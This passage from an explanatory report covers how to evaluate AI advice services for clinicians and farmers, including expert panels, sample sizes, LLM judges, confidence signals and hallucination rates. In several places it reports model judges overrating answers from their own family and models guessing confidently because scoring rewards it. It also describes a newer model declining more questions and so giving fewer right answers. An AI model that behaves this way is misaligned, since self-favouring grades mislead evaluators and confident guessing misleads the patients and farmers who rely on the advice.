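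Panels of three general practitioners then judge each referral decision twice, first from the transcript alone and later also knowing how the patient was after 5 or 14 days and, for referred patients, seeing any form the health centre sent back. Judgements from transcripts are probably a good enough standard for referrals if the verdicts rarely change, and if many change, the evaluator can see which kinds of illness the panel misjudges from transcripts alone. PATH expected results in September 2025 and the protocol gave December, but none appear to have been published yet.

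The second verdict isn't necessarily better than the first. Suppose two in 100 feverish children with certain symptoms are seriously ill. Sending all of them to the health centre may be right, although 98 would have recovered at home. A doctor who knows that a particular child recovered may judge the referral unnecessary, a mistake known as *hindsight bias*. The child may also have recovered because of treatment at the health centre, so the outcome itself depends on the decision. One remedy is to judge groups of similar patients instead of single cases.

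The study also excludes emergencies and recordings without a full history, so it can't test the most urgent referrals or the most confused consultations. The sample size calculation assumes that health workers make the right decision 73.3% of the time, based on general practitioners' answers to the earlier Rwandan vignettes. Menon and colleagues point out that health workers may do worse, and the know-do gap is another reason to expect this.

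### Leaves, soil and harvests

An evaluator can test extension workers in much the same way as clinicians. In the study of rice farmers' questions in Kano State, only other experts scored the extension workers. A stronger test of diagnosis would use diseased cassava leaves in which a laboratory had already identified the virus. Extension workers would name the disease and say what they would advise. To measure what they do in practice, the evaluator could have a farmer bring one of these leaves to their office on an ordinary working day. The workers should agree to such visits beforehand, without knowing the dates.

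Researchers can check an extension worker's fertiliser advice against soil tests. The worker recommends a dose for each of, say, 20 fields, and a laboratory then measures the nutrients in the soil. This would show whether the worker recommends the same dose whatever the soil contains. But agronomists have to rely on earlier trials to work out the right dose from the nutrient measurements, and those trials may have used different soils or crop varieties.

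Only a harvest shows whether the advice worked. In a *plot trial*, the farmer or researcher treats neighbouring plots differently and compares the yields. The Bihar farmer could put urea on one half of the field by the model's advice and on the other half by an agronomist's. Both halves have the same farmer and weather, and similar soil, so a modest number of farms is enough. If the difference between two halves typically varies by 20% of the average yield, an 80% chance of detecting a true 10% gain takes:

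7.85 × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 32 farms

A plot trial tests the advice but not the service, because the researcher makes sure that the farmer follows the instructions. To test the service, the evaluator has to give it to some farmers and not to others. Yields differ much more between farms than between halves of a field. If they vary by 40%, the same 10% gain takes:

2 × 7.85 × (40 ÷ 10)² ≈ 251 farms in each group

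If only a third of the farmers follow the advice, the average gain drops to a third and the number of farms needed rises ninefold, to about 2,260 in each group. (The percentages are invented.) A disappointing result would also be hard to interpret, since the advice might have been bad, or good but too expensive to follow.

Even a thousand bean plots in Embu in 2026 would show only whether February sowing beat March sowing that year, not which is the better rule for next year, because every plot would have had the same year's weather. This is why the simulated harvests behind the national sowing advice covered 22 years. Yield can also mislead, because a farmer who harvests 10% more may have spent more on extra fertiliser than the extra crop is worth. The value of the crop minus the cost of growing it is a better measure.

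### When judgement has to do

Michigan Public (July 2026) reported that a clinical officer at Penda credited AI Consult with helping her find a baby's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She may well be right, and the trial could still have missed such a benefit because these cases are rare. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients in its main analysis died or went into hospital.

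The usual formula for comparing two percentages shows how quickly the numbers grow. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting the effect and include the trial's allowance of 50% extra for patients who share a clinician:

| Effect of the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | about 7,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | about 32,000 |
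| Deaths and hospital stays fall from 0.4% to 0.3% | about 164,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable result for a tool that only comments on notes. They report that detecting modest changes in rare events would require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. The clinics would probably be using a different model before a trial of that size finished.

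Slow outcomes are even harder to use. It can take years to see whether blood pressure tablets prevented strokes or whether fertiliser advice exhausted the soil. An evaluator can measure an earlier result, such as blood pressure after three months, if good evidence links it to the final outcome. Other advice cannot ethically be tested in a trial, such as a model's recommendation that a pregnant woman take a drug known to be unsafe.

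Where expert judgement is the only practical standard, the evaluator can make it better informed. Raters should, where possible, have seen the patient or the field, and should have the test results before they grade. If they work from notes, a second clinician should examine a random sample of the same patients so that the evaluator can estimate how much the notes leave out. Cheap tests are worth adding even if they settle only a few questions. In Kano, a test for urinary infection cost about 50 cents, and the extra anaemia tests revealed that the physicians were missing most of the anaemia.

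## Using language models as judges in place of local experts

Having experts check every answer is too expensive for a large advice service. Rutunda and colleagues estimated the cost if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked a model one question every working day. They assumed that a check would cost a tenth of the US$9.17 they had paid senior doctors. With 240 working days, that comes to:

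$0.917 × 60,000 × 240 ≈ $13.2 million a year

At the full rate it would be $132 million. A service can estimate the average quality of its answers by grading a random sample. Grading 1,000 answers a month at the full rate would cost about $110,000 a year. If 5% of answers were bad, each month's estimate would usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the truth. But the sample would miss most of the individual answers that could hurt someone.

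An LLM judge can evaluate every answer. The most expensive one that Williams and colleagues tested in Rwanda, Claude Opus 4.1, cost about 12 cents per evaluation, or $1.7 million a year for the same questions. They put this at one seventy-fifth of the doctors' rate, but the doctors' fee seems to have covered six answers. If the 12 cents covered only one, the judge cost closer to one thirteenth as much per answer. Judging an answer also cost about 30 times as much as generating it.

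### What a judge receives

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the question, the answer and the rubric. The evaluator may also include examples of scored answers, a passage from a guideline, or a reference answer. The judge returns a score for each criterion, often with a short reason, in a format that software can read. If the evaluator combines scores from several judges, the group is called a *jury*.

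Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies for *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that language models' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. They warn that a model may rate an answer higher because it is the first of two, is longer, reads fluently despite weak reasoning, or comes from a related model.

A reference answer makes the judge's task much easier. The judge doesn't need to know how much urea half an acre of rice in Bihar needs if it can compare the advice with the reference and see that one gives 24 kg and the other 12 kg.

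### Five judges in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues had five models score the answers that the Rwandan clinicians had already graded. Each model received the full rubric, an instruction to ignore length and phrasing, and four examples of human scores. The published methods mention no reference answer.

A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. In the table, the effect of length is the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose with each standard deviation of extra length. The last column shows how much further the judge's scores were from the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English.

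| Judge | Criteria matched, of 11 | Overall tendency | Effect of length | Change in Kinyarwanda (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close to clinicians | 2.57 | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh | 1.20 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Very lenient | 3.38 | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | 1.98 | −0.13 |

For the clinicians, the effect of length was 1.20. Claude's scores came closest to the clinicians' average, but length affected them much more, even though Claude was instructed to ignore it.

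Four of the five judges did worse in Kinyarwanda, though Gemini's change could be due to chance and Claude's was tiny. The Kinyarwanda test also had only about 100 questions.

All the judges failed at assessing demographic bias. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw bias in some answers and disagreed about which. The judges were better at assessing whether answers fit local conditions.

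Combining the judges helped a little. The best jury, weighted mostly toward Claude and Gemini, matched the clinicians on five criteria. That number is probably inflated, because the researchers chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores. A jury that gave all five models equal weight matched them on only one.

On individual answers, weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between clinicians (after discussion) and 0.53 between models. So agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that a clinician would agree with them.

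### A jury in South Africa

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with models of the same generation. Panels of two specialists studied 300 cases from South African public hospitals, agreed on a diagnosis for each and wrote down their reasoning. They then scored 330 diagnoses, 300 by AI models and 30 by the doctors on the ward, from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

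The jury's score was the average of the scores given by Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. A second panel of specialists rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses. Both the jury and the second panel received the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the ground truth, but not the full case notes.

The table shows how well each agreed with the first panel. *Rank correlation* measures only how similarly two raters order the diagnoses, while weighted kappa also falls if one rater is stricter than the other.

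| Criterion | Rank correlation: jury | Rank correlation: second panel | Kappa: jury | Kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Other conditions considered at admission | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury has a large lead in rank order but only a small one in kappa, because its scores averaged about a point lower than the first panel's. The second panel's figures are very rough because they cover only 30 diagnoses.

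Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe misses, where the first panel gave a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The jury missed 4.2% of the risky diagnoses and the second panel 16.7%. These percentages fit four misses out of 95 and two out of 12, so one fewer miss would have halved the second panel's rate. The jury's strictness also helped keep its rate low, since even a useless rater who gave every diagnosis the lowest safety score would have no severe misses.

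Some of the misses had simple causes. In one case, the panel was worried because a stroke patient was young, but the jury's prompt left out the patient's age. In another, the panel marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis even though it was on the list.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that only the jury in South Africa had reference diagnoses. Local specialists had already done the difficult work of diagnosing the cases, and the jury compared other diagnoses with theirs. In Rwanda, the judges had to supply the medical and local knowledge themselves. Williams and colleagues suggest that adding detailed Rwandan guidelines to the prompt might narrow the gap.

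HealthBench results support the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues note that GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5, matched physicians on all 34 criteria that HealthBench's developers checked. HealthBench's case-specific criteria also put doctors' knowledge in the prompt.

But the two studies also measured success differently. The South African jury gave scores 0.9 to 1.3 points below the panel's on all four criteria, so before any correction it would have failed the Rwandan test on every one. The tasks also differed in difficulty, because comparing two diagnoses is easier than judging how much harm a piece of advice might do.

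A direct test would run the same judges on the Rwandan answers with and without a reference. The panel would have to write the references, because it had found the original clinicians' answers incomplete.

If the reference answers explain most of the difference, judges are much more useful for comparing models than for monitoring a live service. Local experts can write 500 reference answers once, and a judge can use them for every new model. In a live service, a health worker's new question has no reference answer, and writing one would probably take a clinician at least as long as grading the model's reply. The evaluator can prepare answers to common questions in advance, but for other questions the Rwandan result is the better guide to how well a judge will perform.

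A judge with a reference also repeats the reference's mistakes, such as an outdated planting date for Embu. Rouillard and colleagues used this weakness to help choose cases for the panel. They had the jury score AI diagnoses against the ward doctors' diagnoses, and selected just over half of the 300 cases because every model had scored badly on them. The panel disagreed with the ward in 137 cases, and did so more often where the jury's safety scores were lower. When several good models all fail a question, the evaluator should check the reference first.

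### Weak correlations in India and Kenya

Hamna and colleagues used GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M as judges for Samiksha, which has no reference answers. The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.13 with the data workers' scores and 0.40 with each other. Both judges gave nearly everything top marks, which left little variation to correlate. The data workers had no medical training, so their errors may explain some of the mismatch.

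The judges and the data workers still ranked the three tested models in broadly the same order by average score. When they compared answers in pairs, however, the data workers and Sarvam-M preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Some of the answers Sarvam-M judged were its own.

In the AIEP study, Collis and colleagues found low to medium correlations between an LLM judge's ratings and the agronomists', which were better than those for older automatic measures such as counting shared words. They conclude that a judge can be a good substitute for experts in a broad assessment. This seems too optimistic on their evidence. The agronomists rated all the models highly, so a judge that gave every answer a high score would have produced similar averages. Including answers known to be bad would test whether a judge can detect them, as it does with human raters.

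### Newer judges

The judges in these Rwandan, South African and Indian tests date from 2024 and 2025. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Ten physicians and nine models marked short answers to German medical questions as correct or incorrect, and the physicians had a reference answer on the screen. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus (kappa 0.69) almost as well as a typical physician agreed with the other nine (kappa 0.71).

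Four of the five models that graded their own answers overrated them by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with judges from other model families. Rouillard and colleagues found no clear bias of this kind. Because the findings differ, evaluators should check for it each time or use a judge from a different family.

Hospitals that can't send patients' records to an outside company need models they can run themselves. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models as judges on German hospital documents. They caught between 13% and 90% of harmful errors, depending on the model and the prompt. Swapping the order of two discharge summaries reversed the judges' choice in 17% to 34% of pairs. In a case study, replacing the experts with a model judge changed the winner in 42% of comparisons.

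German is far better covered in training data than Kinyarwanda, so good results in German are only weak evidence that a model can judge well in Rwanda. Failures in German are more informative, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order of two German texts may well have the same problem in Kinyarwanda.

### Calibrating a judge on expert scores

If a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient, the evaluator can correct its scores using a sample that experts have also scored. Rouillard and colleagues did this with *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that a higher score from the judge should never translate into a lower score from the experts:

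1. Group the sample by the judge's score, and calculate the experts' average score for each group.
2. If a group has a lower average than the group below it, merge the two and use their joint average. Repeat until the averages never fall.
3. Replace each new score from the judge with the average for its group.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Judge's score | Answers | Experts' average | Calibrated score |
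|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The experts' average falls from 3.2 in the second group to 2.9 in the third, so the two groups merge into one with an average of (30 × 3.2 + 20 × 2.9) ÷ 50 ≈ 3.1.

Rouillard and colleagues calibrated each of the three models separately on each criterion, using the 330 diagnoses that the first panel had scored. To test the method, they repeatedly fitted it on four fifths of the sample and checked it on the remaining fifth. Calibration removed the jury's average gap from the panel and reduced its typical error (root mean square) on the diagnosis score from about 1.4 points to 1.0. They then used the calibrated jury to score 3,034 further diagnoses, far more than the panels could have graded.

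An error of one point on a five-point scale is acceptable when averaging scores over hundreds of answers, but not when deciding whether the advice given to one patient is safe. The calibrated jury also needs another test for severe misses, because calibration raised its safety scores by almost a point on average.

Calibration cannot correct for problems that a judge fails to detect. If a judge gives every answer 5 for demographic bias, the calibrated scores will also all be the same. Calibration also doesn't remove a preference for length, because a good short answer and a mediocre long one may get the same score from the judge and therefore the same correction. In Rwanda, GPT-5 might be a better judge to calibrate than Claude, because its main fault was harshness and length affected its scores no more than it affected the clinicians' scores.

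The correction applies only to the conditions the sample covers. GPT-5 became harsher in Kinyarwanda and MedGemma became more lenient, so each language needs its own expert scores. Each new version of the judge also needs a new calibration.

### Which answers experts should still read

In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from Google describes LLM judges as a bridge between benchmarks and expert review, with human judgement as the ground truth for checking the judges. In practice, the judges could read everything and pass a small share on to people:

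- any answer that at least one judge scores as unsafe
- any answer on which the judges differ by more than one point
- a random sample of the answers that all the judges passed

If the first two rules select 2% of the Rwandan questions and the random sample adds 0.5%, doctors would read 1,500 answers a day. At the full $9.17, that would cost about $3.3 million a year. Each judge as expensive as Claude Opus 4.1 would add $1.7 million.

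The random sample is essential because model judges share many of the same mistakes. In eight cases from South Africa, at least one model severely underestimated the risk, and in five of those, most of the jury did. Judges also rarely report that they can't assess an answer. In the German test, the typical physician declined to grade about 14% of answers to the hardest questions, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini graded every answer.

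If doctors read 300 answers that the judges had passed and found none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At 60,000 questions a day, that would be up to 600 dangerous answers.

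## How a model can signal that a question lies beyond its knowledge

In a large service, doctors can read only a small share of the answers, and the judges that choose which ones they read miss some dangerous answers. It would help if the model that writes the answers also flagged the questions it was likely to get wrong. The right way to flag a question depends on why the answer is in doubt.

### Four reasons to hold back

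| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Does a bean variety sold only in Embu resist rust? | Decline, and suggest who may know |
| The question lacks context | How much urea should I put on my rice? | Ask for the transplanting date and the field size |
| Sources conflict | Two current manuals give different fertiliser doses for the same crop | Show both, and explain where each comes from |
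| The answer has changed | Have the long rains reached Embu? | Give the latest answer and its date |

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test with questions that have no direct answer, counts "I don't know", strong doubt and remarks about a flaw in the question as abstention. This is enough to measure how often a model abstains. But a farmer who forgot to mention the size of the field needs the model to ask for it, and "I am not sure" doesn't help. An evaluator of an advice service should therefore record which kind of reply the model gave.

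### Where a signal can come from

The simplest signal is *stated confidence*, in which the model is prompted to give an answer and the percentage chance that it is correct. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. However, the percentage is itself generated text, and nothing ties it to how often the model answers similar questions correctly.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model calculates for every possible next token before it writes one. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. Free text is harder because the probability is spread over different wordings. "Mid-March" and "the second week of March" can each have a low probability even if the model would recommend the same planting date every time. Some companies also don't reveal their models' token probabilities.

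The evaluator can instead ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the wording, and measure how often the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* is a refined version of this:

1. Collect, say, ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another model.
3. Calculate the share p of answers in each group, and add up −p × ln(p) over all groups.

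If eight of ten answers recommend planting beans in mid-March and two recommend mid-February, the semantic entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.50. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

Samples can disagree because the model lacks the fact or because the question lacks context. If ten replies to the urea question range from 12 to 120 kg, for example, each reply may assume a different field size. To find out which, the evaluator can add the missing details and ask again. If the replies now agree, the original question lacked context.

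A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. To train one, a researcher records the activity while the model answers thousands of questions with known answers. Some evidence suggests that internal activity contains information that the final answer loses. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied calibration in over 100 languages by examining the layers of calculation inside models. In one example, a model's 26th layer favoured the right answer to a Chinese question, but its 32nd and last layer was confidently wrong.

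Probes need access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A probe's standard of correctness also comes from the reference answers used to train it. If those answers come from a textbook, the probe predicts agreement with the textbook, even where local practice differs for good reason.

The last signal comes from outside the model. Many services search a collection of documents before answering, and the software can check whether the search found anything local and recent. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes labeling every farming document with its source, date and region. If the evidence is insufficient, the model should express uncertainty or send the farmer to a local expert.

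This check can also fail. In Embu, a search on 20 February 2026 would have found an official forecast only two weeks old, but the rains had already come. A search may find nothing because it was done poorly, and a model can ignore a good document or misread it.

### When a model is wrong in the same way every time

In the 2023 study in Kano State, ChatGPT's seed rate for rice was far higher than the local one. Suppose a model gives the higher figure because most of the manuals in its training data describe another region. It will probably give that figure in all ten samples, so semantic entropy is zero. Its token probabilities and stated confidence are also high. These signals reflect how strongly the training data favor one answer, even when that answer is another region's practice.

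Taking more samples from a model will not help show that a question lies beyond its knowledge. Asking a second model may not help much either, because it has probably learned from many of the same manuals. In Rwanda, model judges agreed with one another far more than with clinicians.

A local document, such as a seed guide for Kano, could expose the mistake by contradicting the model. *AgriRegion* (Fanuel, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) restricted a model's search to verified publications of local extension services. It reports 10–20% fewer hallucinations (invented or false statements) than with leading general systems. That reduction is useful but would leave most of the errors in place.

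The evaluator can also ask the same question about several places. If a model recommends the same seed rate for Kano, Punjab and Arkansas, its answer probably doesn't depend on the place. Some good advice is the same everywhere, so this test can only identify answers that someone should check.

*PhantomBench* (2026) cites research showing that models are more likely to invent facts about a concept if it is rare in their training data. The benchmark uses questions about concepts that don't exist, so any confident description is wrong and no expert has to grade it. The paper also found that models behave similarly with invented and rare concepts. An evaluator could likewise ask a model about a bean variety with a made-up name. If the model describes the variety's yield and disease resistance, it will probably also invent details about real but obscure varieties.

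### Measuring whether a signal works

*Calibration error* measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator groups answers by confidence and calculates:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are correct, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

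A signal with low calibration error isn't necessarily useful for deciding which questions to decline. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A second measure, the *AUROC*, tests this ability directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random confidence scores give 0.5.

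For a working service, the most informative figures are coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and the error rate among answered questions. Both depend on the confidence threshold below which the model declines to answer. To see how they trade off, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, calculates the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plots error against coverage. This *risk-coverage curve* starts near zero and climbs as less confident answers are included if the signal is good, but stays flat at the model's overall error rate if the signal is useless.

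### How an average hides local errors

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, of which 800 have well-documented answers and the other 200 depend on local facts.

| | Well documented | Local | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Error if the model answers everything | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Questions declined | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Coverage | 94% | 75% | 90% |
| Error among answered questions | 4% | 36% | 9.3% |

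When the model declines a tenth of the questions, its overall error rate falls from 12% to 9.3%. But 54 of the 150 local answers that people still receive (36%) are wrong.

The signal is also weaker on the local questions. Using it to decline 50 of them removed 26 wrong answers, compared with about 20 if the 50 had been chosen at random. On the well-documented questions, it removed ten wrong answers, compared with two or three at random.

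The average also depends on the mix of questions. If the same model were used in a district where half the questions were local, and its coverage and error rate for each type stayed the same, its overall error rate would nearly double to 18%. Evaluators should therefore report coverage and error separately for each setting and each language.

### One threshold in many languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems that return a probability for each of a fixed set of options. The systems had to identify what the user of a voice assistant wanted, using 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. The software acted on the top option if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed the request to a person.

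When a user asked for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in both English and Swahili. It gave that option a probability of 0.98 in English but 0.52 in Swahili, so only the English speaker would have received an automatic reply. Overall, the software handled 59% of English requests and 36% of Swahili ones. It sent 32% of all Swahili requests to a person even though the model had chosen correctly, compared with 22% in English.

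Among the answers that passed the threshold, no language had an error rate above about 8%, so the main harm was unnecessary work for people and slower service for Swahili speakers. Setting a separate threshold for each language, to allow 5% errors in each, still left English coverage 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages.

Translating requests into English first almost closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold. This is encouraging for services like the trials in Kenya and Bihar, which already translate farmers' questions. But recognising a request for the time is much easier than giving farming advice, and if "paddy rice" is mistranslated as "money", the model could confidently answer the wrong question.

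Grimbly used harder questions and found a more serious problem. The test had 500 exam questions, professionally translated into 16 African languages, and the main analysis covered seven small to medium-sized open models. With token probabilities, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. With stated confidence, it was 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages, which is hardly better than chance.

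Grimbly then measured what share of the African-language questions each model could answer without exceeding its own error rate in English. The average was 7.6%. Even a perfect confidence signal would have raised this only to 51%, because the models were right only about half as often in the African languages as in English. The gap between 7.6% and 51% arose because the models' confidence did not reliably rank right answers above wrong ones.

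A standard correction to the confidence scores, fitted separately for each language, cut the calibration error from 43 points to about 5, but coverage stayed at 7.5%. The correction lowers inflated scores without changing their order, so the wrong answers that had ranked above right ones still did. Repeated sampling didn't help either. For the three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 samples, no confidence threshold brought the error rate down to the English level.

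Language may not be the whole cause. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC in English was only 0.54. Confidence seems to be a poor guide wherever a model finds questions difficult, and these models find translated questions more difficult. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so the data can't separate poor confidence signals from harder questions. In either case, the model's confidence is a less reliable guide for someone who runs a service in Swahili or Hausa.

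The models in this test are much weaker than the best current ones, which may well do better. Making models larger did not by itself solve the problem. In one family, the largest model scored 82% in English, up from 55% for the smallest, but accuracy in the African languages rose only from 30% to 39%.

### Questions about local facts

Translated exam questions test whether a model can handle a language, but not whether it has local knowledge. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 language groups, including Thai, Malay and Portuguese. Only 43 of the 913 non-English questions had a direct answer in English sources. The questions cover customs, history and beliefs, so the results apply only indirectly to medicine and farming. None of the languages is African.

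When models stated more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated, with an error of 34 points. That is far too large for a health worker to rely on the model's stated confidence, though Chen and colleagues call it reasonable. Qwen3-Next had an error of 68 points.

Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite by only four to five points and didn't improve DeepSeek-V3.2's score. Chen and colleagues suggest the gains were limited because search engines cover the local sources poorly and models sometimes failed to use what the search found. A service can't assume that an answer is sound just because the model searched first.

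Claude Opus 4.7 gave a non-committal reply to 39% of the questions, compared with 18% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Wrong answers fell from 34% to 22%, but right answers also fell, from 48% to 40%, or about two fewer right answers for every three fewer wrong ones. The two models may differ in other ways, so caution may not explain all of the change.

The effect was probably uneven across languages. On a combined score that penalises both wrong answers and excessive abstention, Opus 4.7 scored 69 in French and 11 in Chinese. Opus 4.6 had scored 44 in Chinese. A Chinese speaker would have found the newer model much less useful, which the average for all languages doesn't show.

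### How often current models guess

One regular test of guessing is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a firm that tests models independently of their makers. It asks factual questions in six broad fields, one of which is health. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The October 2026 figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

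| Model | Month | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The Gemini models ran at the "high" effort setting and the others at "max". The range shows that a strong model need not guess often.

The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and its 50% rate together imply that it answered about 65% of all questions right and only 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% right and about 5% wrong. Per 100 questions, Opus therefore gave about seven more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. Opus would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did at most slightly more than half as much harm as a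 right answer did good, which may be true of a quiz but is not true of drug doses.

These rates come from questions about general knowledge, and a model may guess more when the facts are local. Applying the same formula to Chen and colleagues' results for older models gives guessing rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 96% for GPT-5.5. The models, questions and scoring all differ from those of Artificial Analysis, so the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to local content. To find out, an evaluator would need to ask the same model about both well-documented and local facts in medicine or farming, and compare the rates.

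### Why models guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking a hard exam. It argues that both training and scoring reward guesses, so developers who tune models to do well on such tests get models that guess.

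Human preferences add to the problem because developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning*, by Huang, Lu and colleagues, found that training models to follow instructions can greatly increase their confidence even in languages with little data. Accuracy improved little or not at all, according to Grimbly's summary of that work.

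Training a model on expert grades can also discourage it from declining to answer. None of the eleven criteria in the Kenyan study gave credit for recognising the limits of an answer, and a reply that declined to name a drug would probably have lost points for omitting critical information.

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points and declining earns nothing, guessing pays only when:

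chance of being right > k ÷ (1 + k)

Artificial Analysis' net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one (k = 1), so a guess raises the expected score if it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward (k = 9), the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. An evaluator could use a small penalty for wrong advice on bean spacing and a large one for wrong advice on a child's medicine.

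Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because adding a separate hallucination test would leave the old incentives in place. Artificial Analysis has partly done this. In the overall index it introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), correct answers to these factual questions count for 10% of the total and not guessing counts for 5%.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and would guess a quarter of the others correctly. If it guesses every time, it gets 70% right and has a hallucination rate of 100%, which earns 7 points out of 15. If it declines whenever it would have to guess, it earns 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for not guessing, or 11 in total. These scores assume that the firm subtracts the hallucination rate from 100%.

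A penalty won't correct a model that is 95% confident in another region's seed rate, because its confidence exceeds even the 90% threshold. If the reference answer comes from the same manuals as the training data, the model gains a point for that answer. The penalty works as intended only if the test includes local questions with reference answers from people who know the local practice. Ideally, those people would also judge when the model should have declined to answer.

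## Testing that signal with local experts and referring questions to them

A reference answer shows whether a model got a question right, but only someone who works locally can say whether the model should have answered at all. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that extension officers at workshops in Ghana checked 135 pieces of pest advice drafted by a language model and made substantive changes to 19. In 16 of these, the officers corrected or added to the pesticide advice, for example with brand names that farmers can buy locally or the amount to mix in one knapsack sprayer. An outsider could have read the drafts without noticing that anything was missing.

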